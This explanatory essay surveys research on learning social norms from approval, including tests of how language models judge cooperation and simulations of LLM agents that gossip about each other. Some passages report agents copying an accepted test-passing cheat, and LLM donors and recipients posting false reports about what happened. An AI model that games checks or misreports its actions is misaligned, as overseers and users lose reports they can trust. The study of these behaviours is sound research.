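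Agents gave an acceptance somewhat less weight when they had reason to distrust it. A note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. A line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest teammates worked much better when the system hadn't already accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labeled as accepted. In an experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings.

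Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and one agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the second problem Vaid tried, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

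The automatic check works like a first-order assessment rule, since it tests only whether the code passes. It conflicted with the written instructions, and most agents followed the check. Similarly, if a manager's software accepts a rota as complete when somebody has put a false name against an empty shift, an AI system that learns from such approval may start filling in false names too.

### Training on what communities say about stories

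The closest practical case to learning from third-party approval is training a model on people's verdicts about conduct they have read about. *Scruples* (2020) collected 32,766 stories from an online community where people describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and usually ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset contains 626,714 verdicts from other members, an average of 19 per story. The median is eight, so a minority of stories received much of the total.

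*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes the dataset used to train Delphi, a model that gives moral judgments on everyday situations. The dataset combines 1.7 million judgments by paid online workers from several existing datasets. The judgments cover both general social norms and actions in short stories that provide context.

Such data include the other party's past conduct only when the person telling the story describes it. If Ann asks the online community whether she was wrong to refuse Bob, readers won't know how often he covers for others unless she tells them. She has a reason to mention the evenings when he didn't cover and leave out those when he did. A model trained on these stories could learn that people excuse refusing a shirker, but only from stories that describe the other person's record.

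False stories do less damage here than a false rumor does in the restaurant. If Ann lies about Bob, readers and the model both rely on her description, so the verdict is still good evidence about how people judge someone who refuses a shirker, even though Bob isn't one. The model also can't mistake Bob's reputation for a better or worse one than readers had in mind, which is a serious problem for a learner that watches real interactions. The verdict is less useful if readers suspect that Ann is lying and judge her for that instead. To judge the real Ann, the model would still need to know whether her story was true.

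*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to Delphi, argues that a model that produces moral judgments would create and reinforce a community's norms as well as describe them, even if its data represented people's opinions fairly. If Ann's colleagues consult such a model before they judge her, their verdicts will partly copy the model's, and a system that later learns from those verdicts will overestimate how many people independently agree.

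### Learning to act under a given rule

A system can also learn an assessment rule for its own benefit. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) study an agent that tries to maximize only its own payoff in a donation game with others whose rules are fixed. Donors choose how much to give, from nothing to the full amount, and the recipient then rates them.

To decide whether to give Bob more, the learner has to estimate how much better Bob would rate it, and how much more Carla would give it as a result. It trains models of how each of the others gives and rates, using only what it can observe. It then calculates how a small change in its own behavior would affect its payoff through this chain of reputations. Standard trial-and-error methods don't use the structure of the chain, and learners trained with them ended up treating everyone the same in the cases where the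 best response depended on reputation.

Lin and colleagues tested the learner against opponents that used versions of simple standing and stern judging. Under simple standing, the best response in their setup was to give fully to everyone. Under stern judging, the learner had to give more to those with good reputations. It learned to do so in seven of ten runs and treated everyone the same in the other three. In the seven successful runs, it earned about 94% as much as a learner with direct access to the others' rules.

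The learner played 100 practice games, giving random amounts, before it could learn to discriminate under stern judging. These games let it see how others judge people who help bad recipients, which learners rarely see if they only watch.

The learner can also use its ratings of others to its own advantage. When the others rated donors only by how much they gave, it learned to give everyone top marks, because players with better reputations then gave it more. When the others used simple standing or stern judging, its ratings stayed close to what donors had given. In another test, where the learner chose both how much to give and how to rate others, it earned 99% of the reference payoff when the same players could meet repeatedly. It earned only 79% when each player could help each other player just once, and in that case it gave everyone the same rating whatever they did.

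### Which learners could represent a second-order rule

To represent a second-order rule, a learner needs the donor's action and the recipient's reputation as inputs, and a way to combine them. A model that gives each input a separate weight and adds the results can represent image scoring, simple standing and shunning, but not stern judging. Under stern judging, helping counts in the donor's favor if the recipient is good and against the donor if the recipient is bad, so no single weight for helping will work. Neural networks don't have this limitation.

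If a learner sees only the act, it can reach the wrong conclusion however much data it has. Suppose everyone is a discriminator, assessment is public, and observers follow simple standing or stern judging. If 5% of attempts to help fail and 5% of verdicts are wrong, about 91% of people have a good reputation in the long run. The learner then sees two kinds of refusal but can't tell them apart:

- failed help to good recipients: 0.91 × 0.05 = 4.5% of interactions, and observers condemn 95% of these
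- refusals of bad recipients: 9.1% of interactions, and observers condemn 5% of these

Observers condemn only 35% of refusals, so a classifier with a 50% threshold, like the one Vinitsky and colleagues used, would predict approval of every refusal, even Ann's refusal of Carla. More accurate observers wouldn't change this, because under these assumptions they never condemn more than half of all refusals. Each failed attempt to help leads on average to one bad reputation and then to one justified refusal, and wrong verdicts lead to more. If enough people also refused good recipients on purpose, the classifier would instead predict disapproval of every refusal, including justified ones.

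| Learner | Could it represent a second-order rule? |
|---|---|
| Classifier Norm Model | Only if one frame shows both the act and the recipient's reputation |
| Bayesian rule induction | Yes, as a rule about whom to help, if reputation is one of the things its norms can refer to |
| Language models in NormGym | Yes, since they write their beliefs in words, but none of the 50 rules requires it |
| Models trained on verdicts about stories | Yes, if the stories mention the recipient's past conduct |
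| The Reciprocity Gradient | Yes, if its designers include the recipient's reputation among its inputs |

Vinitsky and colleagues compare their classifier's input to a child with chocolate on their face. Someone who meets the child can tell that the child took a cookie without having seen it happen. But the chocolate doesn't show whose cookie it was, or whether its owner had stolen it from the child first. They suggest using short video clips instead of single frames, which would help with rules about how someone behaved a moment ago. Short clips might not capture the basis for Bob's reputation for skipping shifts, however, since that could go back months.

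Bayesian rule induction learns from what people do, not from how others react, so it can't tell simple standing from stern judging if all the donors are discriminators. Oldenburg and Tan note that their framework could include sanctions, which would provide the missing evidence.

Language models probably have the best chance of learning such a rule in a new community, since they can describe any rule in words and can read what people say about each other. But the closest rules in NormGym depend on the color of an agent's shirt or on where other agents are standing, not on how anyone has behaved toward others. A harder test would let newcomers in a queue overtake only agents that had jumped the queue before. The models in NormGym could look back at only their ten most recent steps and up to five earlier ones in which someone was sanctioned. To follow this rule, they would have to keep notes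 on who jumped the queue, starting before they knew that this information mattered.

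## AI systems as the judges

If Ann's colleagues copy a language model's verdict on her, the learner picks up the model's assessment rule along with theirs. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models can change people's opinions, though researchers have hardly studied whether people follow the models' advice on who deserves a good reputation.

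### The rules that language models apply

Pires and colleagues tested 21 models released by early 2025. In each prompt, they named a donor and a recipient, told the model whether its previous opinion of the recipient was good or bad, and described the donor helping or refusing to help. They then asked whether the model's opinion of the donor was now "good" or "bad".

The researchers combined every ordered pair of 16 names with five wordings and nine contexts, which gives 10,800 prompts for each of the four cases in a second-order rule, or 43,200 in total. A model's rule is the share of "good" answers in each case. The table shows eight of the 21 models.

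| Model | Helped a good recipient | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 25% | 97% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
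| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |

Of the 21 models, 20 approved of helping good recipients and condemned refusing them. The exception, Llama 2 7B, approved of nearly everything. Of the other 20, 14 also approved of helping bad recipients more than 95% of the time, which fits both image scoring and simple standing. But their approval of refusing bad recipients ranged from 3% to 73%, so they lie at different points between those two rules. Later and larger models in a family were usually closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

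Models from the same company could differ a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved of 62% of justified refusals, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Most of the models agree with the Japanese participants who rated helping a shirker almost as highly as helping a good colleague. Justified refusal is harder to compare, because those participants typically gave it a neutral rating, while the models were instructed to answer only "good" or "bad". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to choose, mostly when the donor had refused or when the prompt didn't state the costs and benefits. The researchers left those answers out, so the figures for these two models cover only the cases they judged.

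The researchers set each model to pick its most likely answer, so a figure such as Grok 2's 51% reflects differences between prompts, not randomness in the model's choices. Context mattered most. When the prompt described a concrete need and stated what the helper would give up and what the help would achieve, models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient than when the prompt was vague. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted verdicts by up to almost 10%. On average, models approved more often when a woman refused a man than when a man refused a woman.

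A learner could infer two different rules from the same model's verdicts on Ann, depending on whether the person asking wrote "Bob needs help" or explained that Bob had to take his daughter to the hospital.

### If everyone adopted a model's verdicts

Pires and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 people who all adopt one model's verdicts. Each person helps everyone, nobody or only those with good reputations, and tends to copy whoever earns more. Help gives the recipient five times what the helper gives up, and acts and verdicts each go wrong 1% of the time.

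When everyone shared the same opinions, people helped in about 96% of interactions under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the models would therefore support cooperation rates between 50% and 75%, and Llama 3.3 70B would support the highest rate.

When opinions were private, the order of the rules reversed. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule fell almost to zero, because stern judges who disagree about a recipient also disagree about the donor. Only rules close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, kept cooperation moderate. Simple standing also did badly, as Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's results suggest it would when the benefit of help is five times its cost.

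The earlier test of whether discriminators are stable helps explain the results for shared opinions. Suppose b = 5 and c = 1, everyone else is a discriminator, and there are no errors beyond the model's own inconsistency. Helping then benefits the donor only if it raises their chance of approval by more than 20 percentage points, so discriminators are stable only if helping a good recipient raises it by more than that and helping a bad one raises it by less. Only three of the 21 models meet both conditions: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Under GPT-4o's verdicts, helping a bad recipient raises the chance of approval by 31 points. That is worth 1.56 in future help, more than the 1 the donor gives up, so discriminators aren't stable, just as under image scoring.

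#### Changing the prompt

Four of the models also received extra instructions saying that their opinions could affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximize cooperation. These instructions moved their rules toward image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping bad recipients rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing them fell from 70% to 44%. After this change, its rule no longer passes the stability test. Asking a model to maximize cooperation could therefore produce a rule that supports less of it, at least where everyone shares the same opinions.

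Asking a model to imagine itself in the donor's place had less predictable effects. Phi-4 became more forgiving, approving of 84% of justified refusals instead of 53%, enough to pass the test. Llama 3.1 8B became harsher, and its approval of helping good recipients fell from 85% to below 50%. When the researchers asked Llama to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, it approved of helping good recipients only 2% of the time.

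#### Newer models

Wei and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2026, using their three-player game with a shared pot. They called the two actions X and Y, so the models wouldn't react to words like "defect", and asked about each case 50 times.

Given only the rules of the game and the players' reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, much as image scoring does. The researchers then told them what the leading eight rules have in common, or that the aim was a norm that sustains cooperation and resists free riders. Both models then approved of withholding more often when the other two players were bad. When only one was bad, they approved of withholding in a minority of cases, although the most robust rules in this game require it.

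This doesn't show that newer models have moved back toward image scoring. Withholding from a shared pot also hurts the player with a good reputation, so a judge who would excuse Ann for refusing Bob might still object to withholding. Nobody appears to have repeated the 43,200 prompts on current models, and the large differences within model families make it risky to guess the results.

### Agents that gossip about each other

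AI agents may also judge other AI agents. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALIGN, a system in which language-model agents play a donation game and gossip about it. Each agent is instructed to maximize its own long-term payoff. Helping takes 1 from the donor and gives the recipient 5, and no two agents meet twice. After each interaction, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism. Later donors can read all the messages before deciding whom to help.

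In a variant, donors could also post a true or false report of what they had done. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs, and how many of their own reports were true.

| Model | Helped, no gossip | Helped, recipients gossip | Helped, donors also report | Donors' reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
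| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 90% |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model, though some models' results varied widely between runs. Three models lost most of this gain when donors could lie, even though recipients could still contradict them. LLaMA 4 Maverick's donors helped 15% of the time and told the truth 15% of the time, which is what would happen if every donor who refused claimed to have helped. One Qwen3-235B donor reasoned that nobody had a track record yet, so conflicting reports would leave others unsure whom to believe.

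Recipients sometimes posted false messages too. One Qwen3-235B agent received a donation but publicly accused the donor of refusing. Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that never helped, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents earned more than these two because the ordinary agents compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping the liars.

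Cooperation among o4-mini agents fell from 98% to 20% when recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 and nobody had agreed what these meant. It rose to 99% once all the agents knew that 1 meant approval.

A learner would have trouble inferring anyone's values from these messages. An o4-mini recipient wrote that it praised a donor because a norm of generosity would maximize its own future payoff. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's cooperation fell from 100% to zero when future payoffs were heavily discounted, so its willingness to help depended on the incentives, and its approval of helping may have too.

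In ALIGN, the judge is the recipient rather than a bystander. If Bob wrote the only public account of Ann's refusal, he would have good reason to leave out the shifts he had skipped. ALIGN also tested an agent that always refused, and the others gradually stopped helping it. But that agent never posted anything, so nobody who refused it faced a complaint. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether these agents would excuse a justified refusal if the recipient complained.

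Some AI agents punish the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes four-player games in which agents choose how much to put into a shared pot and can then punish each other. Some models punished the most conspicuous contributor from the first round, before anyone had a history to react to. A larger model tended to punish low contributors instead. A learner that treated the smaller models' punishments as disapproval would learn that contributing is wrong.

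### Agents that shape a population's reputations

An AI system can also change how people judge each other without giving them advice. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) models 100 people with private opinions who sometimes deal with an artificial agent instead of another person. In the model, which involved no human participants, the agent helps only those it has a good opinion of, and all its copies share the same opinions. People judge the agent only by whether it helps, an assumption based on research into how people judge machines.

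Cooperation was close to zero without the agent under every rule except image scoring. Adding the agent could make cooperation almost universal under all four rules. Under simple standing and image scoring, a small share of interactions with the agent greatly increased cooperation. Under stern judging and shunning, cooperation rose abruptly, but only once that share was larger.

The agent can also reduce disagreement. If people see it helping almost everyone, nearly all of them will think well of it, so they will agree about anyone who helps or refuses it. Disagreement fell under simple standing and stern judging. It rose under shunning, because observers had previously agreed that almost everybody was bad. Under stern judging, disagreement fell only when people judged the agent by a simpler rule than the one they used for each other. When they used the same rule for both, disagreement stayed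 at its maximum however often they interacted with the agent.

Once the agent was refusing to help defectors, most people in the model switched to helping everyone. A learner that watched only the people might then conclude that they don't care about reputations, although they had in effect left it to the agent to refuse defectors.

An agent that helped everyone reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) reports a similar result for shared reputations, finding that machines that help unconditionally give people a reason to stop helping. Machines that discriminate encourage cooperation, but less if people think badly of machines in general.

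In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026), an AI agent chooses the assessment rule itself. At each step, it sees a sample of interactions, including each recipient's reputation, and picks the rule that everyone will use next. It can't see who is a discriminator, an unconditional helper or a defector. Its reward is the level of cooperation. The simulated group has 100 members who share the same opinions, and a recipient of help gains ten times what the helper gives up.

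The agent learned to sustain cooperation, and it generally did better with larger samples. When it saw one interaction per step, it succeeded from only a narrow range of starting groups and used the same rule in very different situations. With 1,000 interactions per step, it succeeded from many more and matched the rule to the group more closely. Larger samples didn't help in groups of mostly unconditional helpers and defectors, probably because hardly anyone there acts on reputations. Choosing rules at random worked much worse than always using image scoring or always using stern judging.

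These results are preliminary, and they assume that people adopt whatever rule the agent picks. If people did, the judgments a second AI system used to learn their values could change whenever the agent picked a new rule. Ann's colleagues might approve of her refusal one week and disapprove the next because the agent had found a better way to raise cooperation, and neither reaction would show what they thought before the agent intervened.

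### When one model's verdicts look like many people's

Suppose the restaurant's staff app uses a language model to draft a comment whenever someone refuses a shift, and an employee posts it with one tap. Because the comment carries the employee's name, the rota system learns from it as if the employee had written it.

In the earlier example, colleagues respond to 100 justified refusals with six approvals, four disapprovals and 90 silences. The app adds one comment each time. If it runs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the model judges as it did in the tests by Pires and colleagues, about 14 of its comments will approve and 86 will disapprove. The rota system will then count about 20 approvals and 90 disapprovals and infer that the staff condemn justified refusal, even though they stayed silent on 90 of the refusals and approved of six of the other ten.

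If the restaurant then switches the app to GPT-4o, the same 100 refusals produce about 75 approvals and 35 disapprovals. The rota system would wrongly infer that the staff had changed their minds.

Rare cases are even easier to distort. The Göttingen experiment suggested starting odds of about 6 to 1 that a person approves of helping a bad recipient. If the app ran on Llama 3.3 70B, whose verdicts condemned such help 73% of the time, its first two comments on such help might well both be disapproving. If the rota system assumed that 5% of verdicts are wrong, those two comments would shift the odds to 60 to 1 that the staff are stern judges.

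If the app recorded which comments it had drafted, the rota system could leave those out and learn from the ten that people wrote themselves. Hearing from more employees wouldn't correct the mistake, because they all use the same app. Giving each employee one vote wouldn't either, since 20 employees' votes could all reflect one model's judgment.

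## Whether approval reveals values or only local norms

Even if the staff write every comment themselves, mean what they write, and all follow one rule that the rota system infers correctly, the system could still do harm by treating that rule as a guide to what is good for the staff.

Bob used to cover shifts for everybody. Then Ann told her colleagues that he never did, and they believed her. Nobody has asked him to cover a shift since, so he can't prove her wrong. When he asks people to cover for him, they refuse, and their colleagues approve of the refusal. If the rota system learns from this approval, it might put Bob's requests at the bottom of its list.

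The argument for learning values from approval has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's verdicts follow a shared rule.
2. The rules that last are those that sustain cooperation.
3. What sustains cooperation is good for the community.
4. So a learner that recovers the rule recovers something the community values.

### Different people, different rules

People in the same experiment often judge by different rules, and they disagree about refusing to help a bad recipient, which is what Bob's colleagues believe they are doing. The argument can still hold despite some disagreement, because refusing to help a good recipient is wrong under all four common rules. If Bob's colleagues learned the truth about him, they would condemn each other's refusals whichever of these rules they followed. A system that has inferred the rule and knows Bob's real record therefore has a reason to reject the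 verdicts it learned from.

This reply works only if a "bad recipient" really does refuse to help. In the models, observers judge people by their labels and never check those labels against anything else. If Bob's colleagues do the same, they are applying their rule correctly when they refuse him. The system can't learn by watching whether they care about his conduct or his label, because their verdicts look the same either way until someone exposes the rumor as false. If they then apologize, his conduct mattered to them, but if they keep refusing him, they cared only about the label.

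In *Alignment is social* (2025), the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that people share processes for settling what is acceptable. Hadfield calls these processes institutions and includes informal ones, such as a conversation about whether it was okay for a coworker to leave the milk out. On this view, an AI system should fit a community's institutions instead of extracting preferences from individuals or following a fixed document. It would need "normative competence", the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what its members accept and punish.

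A normatively competent rota system would try to predict how the staff would judge Bob after discussing his case. Hadfield points out that such discussions have their own norms. For example, people may have to cite a source that others trust, and they lose credibility if they argued the opposite last week when it suited them. Colleagues who held Ann to these standards would ask her for evidence and probably clear Bob. But if the restaurant settles such matters by gossip alone, a system that fits its institutions will accept the gossip.

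Asked whether AI agents should be allowed to change norms, Hadfield called this a separate question that people should settle through their institutions. Hadfield also accepts that societies can get their institutions wrong, and gives as a possible example the free speech rights that let American corporations influence politicians. So the proposal explains how a system could follow the restaurant's norms, but leaves people to decide whether the restaurant treats Bob properly.

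### Rules that last without being useful

Hadfield argues that groups with stable but adaptable institutions did better than others and grew, so their institutions spread. This gives some reason to expect useful rules to last. But shunning can be stable even though it produces little cooperation, and *Reading the Room* points out that group enforcement can stabilize almost any arbitrary rule. Every rule Li and colleagues used in NormGym was arbitrary.

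Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "important" if following it directly benefits someone else, and "silly" if it doesn't. Their main example comes from studies of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers, which seems to serve no practical purpose, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips they took 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly colored feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

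A learner that copied only the useful steps would break Awá norms, because the Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors. In this case, disapproval reveals something people value, even though the rule has no practical use. Mockery also helps a learner distinguish a rule from a habit, since people rarely mock someone for lacking a habit.

*Reading the Room* tested whether language-model agents can distinguish enforced norms from mere habits. A newcomer answered difficult questions alongside two other agents, which shared their reasoning with it only if its messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. In one test, the other agents also had three habits that nobody enforced. One newcomer listed all three as requirements when it described the norm. In general, agents that followed the norm more closely also copied the habits more, and they kept copying even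 when the researchers penalized unnecessary copying. GPT-5.6 Sol did not make this mistake in NormGym, so the result may depend on the model or the setting.

#### What silly rules are good for

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that people can learn from silly rules whether others still enforce the group's rules. In their model, someone breaks a rule unless a bystander is willing to punish them. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Members don't know how many others are punishers, and they leave the group if they expect to lose by staying.

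Silly rules give group members more chances to learn whether rules are being enforced. If 95% of interactions concern silly rules, members see 19 of these for every interaction that concerns an important rule. Members who wrongly fear that enforcement has collapsed are then more likely to discover their mistake before they leave, and if it has collapsed, they leave sooner. Simulated groups with many silly rules did better in both situations, provided the rules placed little burden on members.

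A rough calculation shows why silly rules must demand little of punishers. Suppose 80% of members are punishers, and each member is the victim half the time. An important interaction is then worth 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 on average. Punishers give up a small amount in every interaction to show that they are willing to punish. If that amount is 0.02 and there are 20 interactions for every important one, they lose 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 for each 0.3 they gain, and do better to leave the group. If it is 0.0005, they lose only 0.01. In the simulations, groups with the most silly rules did collapse quickly when the amount was 0.02.

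Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a second benefit of silly rules, which is that they give agents practice in compliance and enforcement. Eight agents at a time gathered berries worth 4 points each. Eating a pink berry reduced the value of later berries to 1 point, but only after 100 steps, so agents had trouble working out which berry had harmed them. In some populations, pink berries were taboo. Any agent that ate one appeared in a different color to the others, which could gain 15 points by hitting it with a punishing beam. The target lost 35 points. Other populations had this taboo and a second one on a harmless berry.

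Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Those with one taboo did, and those with two avoided it even better. Köster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between enforcing a rule and obeying it. An agent that has learned to chase and hit a marked agent can use that skill to enforce any taboo, and agents learn what to avoid more easily once punishment is swift and reliable. People may also carry over what they learn about enforcement. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* studies whether watching others punish some violations teaches people general rules that they then apply to new violations.

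The extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of learning, because each punishment lowers the total and enforcing a useless rule brings no direct benefit. The experimenters also chose the taboos, so the results don't show that groups would develop helpful ones on their own.

These findings are a good reason for an AI system not to ignore a rule just because it looks pointless. But they also make it harder to infer values from verdicts. An observer in the berry world would see agents punish each other in the same way for eating a poisonous berry and for eating a harmless one. To learn which berry is poisonous, it would have to watch what happens to the agents that eat them.

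Silly rules don't excuse the way Bob's colleagues treat him either. In the simulation, a mark always meant that an agent had eaten a taboo berry, and one punishment removed it. Bob did nothing to earn his bad reputation, and it stays with him however often his colleagues refuse him, so nobody learns from his treatment which behavior to avoid. Köster and colleagues compare their marks to outlawry in medieval Iceland, where others could take an outlaw's property without repercussions. If a community outlawed someone by mistake, some neighbors would have stood to gain by not correcting the mistake.

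Refusing Bob isn't a silly rule, since it harms him. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* notes that some norms last even though they do material harm, and that entrenched power helps keep many norms in place. If Ann is popular and Bob has no friends at work, his exclusion can continue even if nobody benefits much from it.

### Cooperation at someone's expense

Suppose the restaurant has 20 employees, and each asks for cover once a month and covers for someone else once a month. As before, cover is worth 5 to the person who gets it and takes 1 from the person who gives it. If everybody takes part, each gains 4 a month. If the others neither cover for Bob nor ask him to cover for them, they still gain 4 each, and Bob gains nothing.

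People now grant 19 of every 20 requests. A system that measured cooperation would report a rate of 95% and find little to correct. Nobody except Bob has a reason to change anything, and competition with other restaurants would add little pressure, since the average gain has fallen only from 4 to 3.8.

The forum post *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* suggests that even rules found in every culture usually apply only within the tribe, so that "do not steal" means "do not steal from us". If so, a learner that watched only members of one tribe deal with each other would see them approve of honesty and wrongly conclude that they value honesty toward everyone.

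Refusing to help shirkers protects cooperation in most of the models, which benefits everybody, including people who might otherwise shirk. But this justifies refusing only people who actually shirk. Groups can also last without refusing everyone who fails to contribute. Hadfield describes a rule among hunter-gatherers that anyone in camp when there is food gets to eat, even if they did nothing to collect it. The same groups may criticize or expel people who never contribute. So a community can condemn shirking and still guarantee everyone a minimum, which a learner would miss if it saw only the condemnation.

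### Approval without endorsement

Even if a rule is good for everyone, people's reasons for approving of those who follow it may be unrelated to the rule. In *Social drives 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that humans have an innate drive he calls "approval reward". This drive makes people feel good when their friends and people they admire seem pleased with them, and bad when those people seem displeased. Imagining these reactions has a similar but weaker effect.

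Byrnes uses this drive to explain why people seek credit, prestige and a reputation for following norms, and also to explain some punishment. Someone whose friends wear baggy jeans can feel proud of mocking a stranger in skinny ones, because the friends would approve. Since people come to care about things partly because others do, they can compete for status over almost anything.

Byrnes argues that people care most about the opinions of friends and those they look up to, and that this is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. If he is right, colleagues who approve when someone refuses Bob may be trying to please Ann, since Bob is an outcast and hardly anyone minds what he thinks of them. The system would then learn more about who is popular in the restaurant than about what the staff value.

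However, approval reward can turn a norm into a value. Byrnes gives the example of someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, they will probably come to see walking as what they really want and reading as a bad habit. Bookish friends would probably have the opposite effect. People also take pride in following norms when nobody is watching. After a year of refusing Bob, his colleagues may sincerely believe that refusing him is right. Their approval of refusals would then be good evidence of what they endorse, but not evidence that Bob deserves to be refused.

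Byrnes's account is speculative. He suggests that the drive depends on small groups of brain cells that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified. A reader objected that a desire for approval could keep punishment going but couldn't start it, since at first nobody would expect to win approval by punishing. Byrnes replied that people may first get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, and that others may then learn to read anger as a sign of what someone cares about and start to show it for effect.

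*Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler explanation. People tend to like what is familiar, and unexpected events often feel unpleasant. Seeing familiar behavior therefore makes people feel good, and they are friendlier to the person doing it. On this account, Bob's colleagues might approve of refusing to cover for him simply because everyone always refuses. The first person to cover for him would make them uneasy, whatever they thought of Bob.

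### Appropriateness instead of values

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that a community has shared values for a learner to find. They argue that societies work, even though their members want different things, because they have ways to prevent and resolve conflict. One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which varies with the place and the people involved. In their view, an AI system should learn this sense and apply it in context, much as people behave differently at home and at the office.

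*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* proposes that people usually decide what to do by asking, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this. They answer from memory and experience, roughly as a language model continues a text. Approval and disapproval influence the answers of everyone who sees or hears about them. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers, even if the prime minister never finds out. The paper calls behavior normative when such sanctions encourage it and the pattern of sanctioning is a convention among a large group of mostly strangers.

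By this definition, the staff's treatment of Bob is a local convention. The norm behind it, if there is one, is the wider disapproval of people who take help and never give it. A system that learned only from this restaurant couldn't distinguish the two. If it were used in another restaurant, it should still apply the wider norm but not the convention about Bob.

The theory doesn't imply that appropriate behavior is good. Leibo and colleagues say that appropriateness can also stabilize bad behavior. But they are also wary of systems that pursue "the right values", because such a system may in practice impose one group's values on everyone else. If the rota system overruled the staff about Bob, it would probably be acting on its developers' idea of fairness.

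Going along with the staff isn't neutral either. Under this theory, habits of judgment change more through repetition than argument. Each time the system put Bob last, everyone who read the rota would see another example of how people treat him. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a similar worry about machines that learn norms from old material, such as children's stories, and keep those norms alive after people have begun to abandon them.

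The staff could also change their minds quickly. In one experiment that the theory draws on, a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25%. If the same held in a restaurant with 20 employees, five people who openly covered for Bob might be enough to change how the rest treat him. A system that had learned to treat him as an outcast would make it harder for those five to start covering for him.

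### When the majority is wrong

Whole societies once accepted slavery, and a system that learned from their approval would have learned to accept it too. The post on social feedback says that popularity is a poor test of what is right and that mobs have done little better than dictators. It also warns that a system trained on everyone's reactions might treat whatever most people believe as true. In the restaurant example, such a system would accept Ann's lie about Bob if most people believed it.

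A commenter replied that people agree on many moral questions, even though they argue about plenty of others. The great majority agree, for example, that fairness is desirable and that human extinction would be very bad. An AI system could learn these shared values and otherwise obey the law and help its users. This is a good reply in Bob's case, since his colleagues would probably agree that nobody should suffer for something they didn't do. It helps less when a majority disagrees about who is entitled to fairness. The post's author accepted that shared values would be a practical place to start, but pointed out that they would still be particular values that some people reject.

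Norms matter even when they are not a reliable guide to what is right. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that AI agents that ignore norms could damage the informal understandings that hold a society together. A rota system that assigned shifts regardless of who had covered for whom would soon annoy the whole staff.

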